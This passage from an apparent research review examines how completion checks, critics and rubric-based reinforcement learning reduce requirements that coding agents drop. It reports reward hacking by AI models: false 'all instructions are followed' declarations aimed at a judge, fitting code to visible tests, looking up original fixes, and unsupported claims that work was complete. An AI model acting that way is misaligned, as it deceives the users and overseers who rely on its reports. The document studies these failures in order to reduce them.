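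The tasks should have different numbers of requirements, such as 4, 8 and 16, and the requirements should be largely independent so that one failure doesn't block the rest. They should include prohibitions and requirements that apply at the end of the task, since a list of steps is likely to miss both. In some tasks, a requirement should change partway through. Reviewers who don't know which trial condition a result came from would sort each requirement into one of four groups: met, attempted but wrong, reported to the user as unmet, or dropped. Without those groups, the trial couldn't distinguish a list that made agents better at coding from one that made them forget less.

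If agents dropped 10% of requirements without a list and 7% with one, researchers would need about 1,350 requirements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 170 tasks with eight requirements each. They would need more tasks if omissions tended to occur in the same ones, and fewer if they compared the two conditions task by task.

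The researchers should also record how often an agent ticks every item and still drops a requirement. Users see the list while the agent works and may take a full set of ticks as proof that everything is done. A list could reduce omissions but make the remaining ones harder to notice.

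## Trials of completion checks and of training on full requirement lists

A checklist that an agent writes and ticks off itself can omit the same requirements as the agent's work. Two other remedies don't depend on such a list. One is a completion check, in which a program or a second model compares the result with the requirements before the agent may stop. The other is training the model to meet every requirement.

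### How a completion check works

For the data-import program, a completion check could work like this:

1. The agent sends its final message or calls a completion tool.
2. The scaffold holds the message back and gives the checker the developer's instruction and access to the files.
3. The checker tests each requirement. For example, it searches the three files for calls to `parse_row` and compares the closing list with the files that changed.
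4. If a requirement is unmet, the scaffold tells the agent which one, and the agent goes back to work.
5. The check repeats until the result passes or the agent reaches a limit on rounds.

A person can write the list of requirements to check, a model can extract it, or the checker can read the instruction and decide what to test. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checks, also looks for rules that the task doesn't state. Without those rules, its main score fell from 0.787 to 0.472 on a dialogue benchmark but didn't change on coding tasks.

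### A program with a complete list

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a check based on a fixed list of required answers. The tasks used invented data and asked for answers such as totals, rankings and comparisons between dates. The agent had to link each answer to the tool result that supported it. A program then checked that no required answer was missing, that the tool results concerned the right item and date, and that it could recompute each answer from those results.

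The most relevant test used 36 submissions that each lacked one required answer. The full program rejected all 36, but it accepted them all without the step that looks for missing answers. Checking only the submitted answers wasn't enough, because they can all be right while a required one is missing.

Liu also compared the program with two other checks, starting from 66 finished and 66 unfinished states.

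| Check | Unfinished work accepted | Finished work sent back | Supported completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system's stopping rule | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Model that reads the full trace | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Program with the list | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

The program has a perfect record partly because it tests much the same conditions that define a supported answer. Real instructions rarely come with a complete list of such conditions. The program also left most of the unfinished work undone. Assuming all 66 finished states ended in supported completions, only 31 of the unfinished ones did, compared with 26 under the existing rule. The main benefit was that the other unfinished runs no longer ended with an unsupported claim of completion.

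### Following each requirement into the code

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDev*, tested a checker that has to work out the list from a longer description. TraceDev builds programs from use cases, which describe step by step what a user does and how the software responds. Separate agents rewrite the use case in a standard form, design the program, write it and test it. Another agent, the validator, looks for gaps:

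1. It splits the use case into items, such as starting conditions and steps.
2. A language model matches each item to a part of the design.
3. A program searches the code for each part of the design.
4. A model reports the missing links, and the agents have up to three rounds to repair them.

In one example, an older system called ChatDev wrote a program for editing tourist information but left out the condition that the user must be logged in. In TraceDev, that condition should show up as an item with no link to the code.

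Removing the validator lowered TraceDev's semantic coverage from 54.78% to 39.91%. Semantic coverage is the share of 962 test cases for which a language model judged that the code implemented the described behavior, so the drop is about 143 cases. Without the validator, TraceDev scored slightly below ChatDev's 41.58%.

This is fairly direct evidence that comparing work with requirements reduces omissions, but it comes from one dataset and one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which both wrote and judged the code. Judge models can miss unmet requirements, as they did in Harada and colleagues' tests. The validator also corrects the design before any code exists, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a check at the end. Even with the validator, about 45% of the test cases described behavior that the judge didn't find in the code.

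A link also doesn't prove that the code works. When Chen and colleagues removed the testing agent instead, the programs stayed almost the same length but the share of test cases that passed fell from 47.19% to 13.9%, so the validator and the tests evidently catch different problems.

### Rechecking by the agent or a separate critic

Who does the checking also matters. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of prompting or checking agents. They tested seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The table shows the average change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points.

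| Method | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, given at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | -1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | -0.3 to +3.6 |
| Agent rechecks its own work before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | -0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic checks the work | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The separate critic was another model, cheaper than all but one of the coding models. It started in a fresh context and could run its own tests. In two of the four critic designs, including the one with the largest gain on Terminal-Bench, it also received the record of the agent's run. On SWE-bench Verified, the best form of self-checking did almost as well as the critic but cost much more. Designs that rejected the agent's attempt to finish cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as an ordinary run, and those with a critic cost at most 1.25 times as much.

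The critic helped by trying cases the agent hadn't considered. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared the work complete. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern didn't match it. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed. The critic had caught a mistake here rather than a dropped requirement. Zhang and colleagues counted solved tasks, so the gains don't show how many omissions the critic caught.

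In another case, closer to a dropped requirement, Qwen3.7-Max had to set up request logging on a web server. It stopped with part of its plan unfinished in an ordinary run, but when given a reminder during the work, it checked the server's settings, responses and log file, and passed.

Additional rounds of review brought diminishing gains on Terminal-Bench, where agents solved 62.7% of tasks after one round, 65.6% after two and 66.1% after four.

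### False alarms and endless loops

A check can also break work that was already correct. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a website with several branches. When asked to recheck its work, it published test pages and left them there, so it failed a task it had passed without the recheck.

A faulty checker makes this more likely. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write programs to check work in online office services. One task was to assign a record to someone without changing its status. The status was "Active" when a model wrote the checking program, and the model wrote the program to require that value. In a later run the status started as "Dormant", so the program rejected the correct result and accepted one in which the status had wrongly changed to "Active".

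Ning and colleagues then used such programs to decide when agents could stop. Each program checked two continuations of the same piece of work, one from an early point and one from the agent's normal ending. In 32 of the 33 cases where the program had made no errors in earlier tests, the agent delivered the right result both times. It did so in only 1 of the 11 cases where the program had made an error. Task difficulty could explain part of the difference, since harder tasks may lead to both faulty programs and poor work. But whenever a program's feedback turned a correct result into a wrong one, the program was faulty.

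The checks also did worse than simply asking the agent to finish the original request and preserve completed work. When the program rejected a result, it didn't identify which requirement had failed. Naming the requirement might have helped, but the experiment didn't test this.

More tests don't necessarily make a checker better. Removing the component of *Veritas* that turns rules and evidence into verdicts made the system write more tests but reject more correct results.

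Because a faulty check may never pass, most systems limit the number of rounds. TraceDev allows three rounds for missing links and five for failed tests. *NavHarness* (2026), a system for robot navigation, limits its check so that the judge can't indefinitely prevent the robot from stopping. It also records failed or unresolved checks as "unknown". For an office or coding agent, the equivalent would be a final message that names the requirements it couldn't confirm. Without that message, the agent could still drop a requirement after reaching the limit.

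### Asking about problems before the work starts

Chen and Arifuzzaman argue in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* that models often fail silently because their instructions don't include looking for problems. The paper's tasks involve preparing data with hidden traps. In one task, a file has a single cell for each date that lists all the companies in a stock index. An agent that reads only the first company produces a normal-looking table for one stock instead of the whole index.

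They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a four-stage process:

1. *Plan*: a model lists the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should cover.
2. *Run*: the agent does the work with the plan in its instructions.
3. *Verify*: a model reads the answer, and a program checks its format.
4. *Resolve*: if the answer fails, the agent tries again with corrections, or the process asks for a person's help.

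With this process, the agent reported 90% of problems, up from 74%. Many of these problems weren't stated requirements. When the prompt did point to a specific problem, the reporting rate rose from 76% to 93%, so the process also helped the agent act on information it already had.

The average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Planning accounted for 57% of the gain, more tolerant handling of badly formatted answers for 48%, and verifying and retrying for only 6%, while tasks that got worse subtracted about 10%. Verification may help little when the verifier has no new evidence. The verifying model saw the answer and the result of a format check but didn't test the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues' critic could run tests.

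The process didn't help two weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped too soon, and GPT-4o-mini ran out of context. It is therefore plausible that Haiku 4.5 fails because nobody asks it to look for problems, but that explanation doesn't apply to every model.

### Why tests don't teach untested requirements

Training could reduce the need for these checks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely, so what the model learns depends on how the attempts are scored.

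Suppose a model attempts the data-import task three times and passes the visible tests each time. In attempt A it meets five of the eight requirements, in B it leaves out only the closing list of files, and in C it meets all eight. The table shows three ways to score the attempts.

| Attempt | Requirements met | Visible tests | Partial credit | All-or-nothing credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 8 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
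| B | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 0 |
| C | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A common training method compares each attempt's score with the group average. With visible tests alone, every attempt scores the same, so training doesn't encourage the model to update the manual or list the files. With partial credit, the average is 0.83 and B scores slightly above it, so training would encourage B a little even though it dropped a requirement. With all-or-nothing credit, only C scores above average.

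All-or-nothing credit works poorly when a model rarely meets every requirement. A model that meets each of eight requirements 60% of the time will meet all eight in fewer than 2% of attempts (0.60^8). Most groups of attempts will then contain no success, so every attempt in them will score zero. Partial credit still separates better attempts from worse ones, so it seems better suited to weak models and long lists, and all-or-nothing credit to models that already succeed fairly often.

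### Training on complete lists

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick by rewarding an answer only if it met every requirement in the prompt. One model turned each prompt into a rubric of separately checkable requirements, and another judged whether the answer met them. On a benchmark of over 1,600 prompts with rubrics written by people, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. If each prompt had about 7.5 independent requirements, the share of individual requirements met would have risen from roughly 91.5% to 93%.

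Partial credit raised the all-met rate to only 53.6%. He et al. report 55.7% for a mixture of partial and all-or-nothing credit, but the mixture's three category scores average 52.8%, so the 55.7% is probably a mistake. Partial credit did best at following instructions from earlier in a conversation (64.4%, compared with 56.4% for all-or-nothing credit), but on complex single prompts it scored 49.8%, well below the 60.7% before training. All-or-nothing credit did best overall, but the comparison doesn't show that it is always better.

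During early training, the model also learned to add false declarations of completion, such as "all instructions are followed", which could lead the judge to give an undeserved reward. He and colleagues reduced the problem by training a better judge and adding two requirements to every rubric, one against unnecessary self-evaluation and one against answers that break off mid-sentence.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, used longer lists, creating 30,000 training examples, many with more than ten requirements. They found properties of existing answers, such as length or tone, and turned these into requirements. They first trained small models on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning with partial credit. The table shows how often versions of Llama 3.1 8B met every requirement at four levels of difficulty, each with more requirements than the last.

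| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own instruction training | 15.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| RECAST examples | 18.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| RECAST examples and partial credit | 17.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

Partial credit helped at the three harder levels, where complete successes were rare. This fits the argument that weak models need credit for incomplete answers, although Guo and colleagues don't report a comparison with all-or-nothing credit. The gains are small in absolute terms. The scores move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 prompts per level. If so, the model with partial credit met every requirement in only about six more answers at Level 4 than Meta's version did. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 13.5% at that level.

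Both studies trained models to write single responses, so they don't show whether a model would still update a manual after hours of coding. The models are also old, and a stronger model might gain less from the same training. He and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 77.9% on the same benchmark, far above the trained Llama.

### Why one reward isn't enough

More recent work on coding agents comes from the developers of the Qwen models. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, judge a reward by three criteria:

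- *Scalability*: it is cheap enough to use on many training tasks.
- *Faithfulness*: it reflects what the user wanted, not just a small part of it.
- *Robustness*: it remains reliable when a model gets better at exploiting its weaknesses.

They argue that a reward should be scalable, faithful to what the user wanted, and robust to exploitation, but that most rewards meet only two of these criteria. Tests scale well and are fairly robust but cover little of what the user wanted. A language model can judge more of it at scale, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Human experts' judgments are faithful and robust, but experts can't review millions of attempts.

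Faithfulness is the criterion most relevant to dropped requirements. To improve it, the Qwen Team uses an agent to check whether each training task has a clear instruction and tests that match that instruction. Checking the match was harder than checking clarity, and the agent's best score was about 81 out of 100 against human labels.

During training, models can learn to pass even good tests without properly solving the task. In a review of one Qwen model's runs, 30% showed signs of fitting the solution to the visible tests. The Qwen Team added monitoring for this and other shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. Together with the task checks, the monitoring reduced the share of tasks solved through shortcuts from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks and raised the share solved legitimately from 40.22% to 60.53%. The model is more recent than those in the rubric studies,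 but these results measure solved tasks, not dropped requirements.

The Qwen Team also use feedback from real users as a reward, and they consider it the most faithful signal. But users can't report omissions they don't notice, so this reward will miss them, as the logs do.

For long tasks, an agent checks the finished code against the specification over several rounds. Training on examples chosen this way worked better than training on the same number chosen at random. The agent does much the same job as a completion check, so training does little to teach the model to meet any requirement the agent regularly overlooks.
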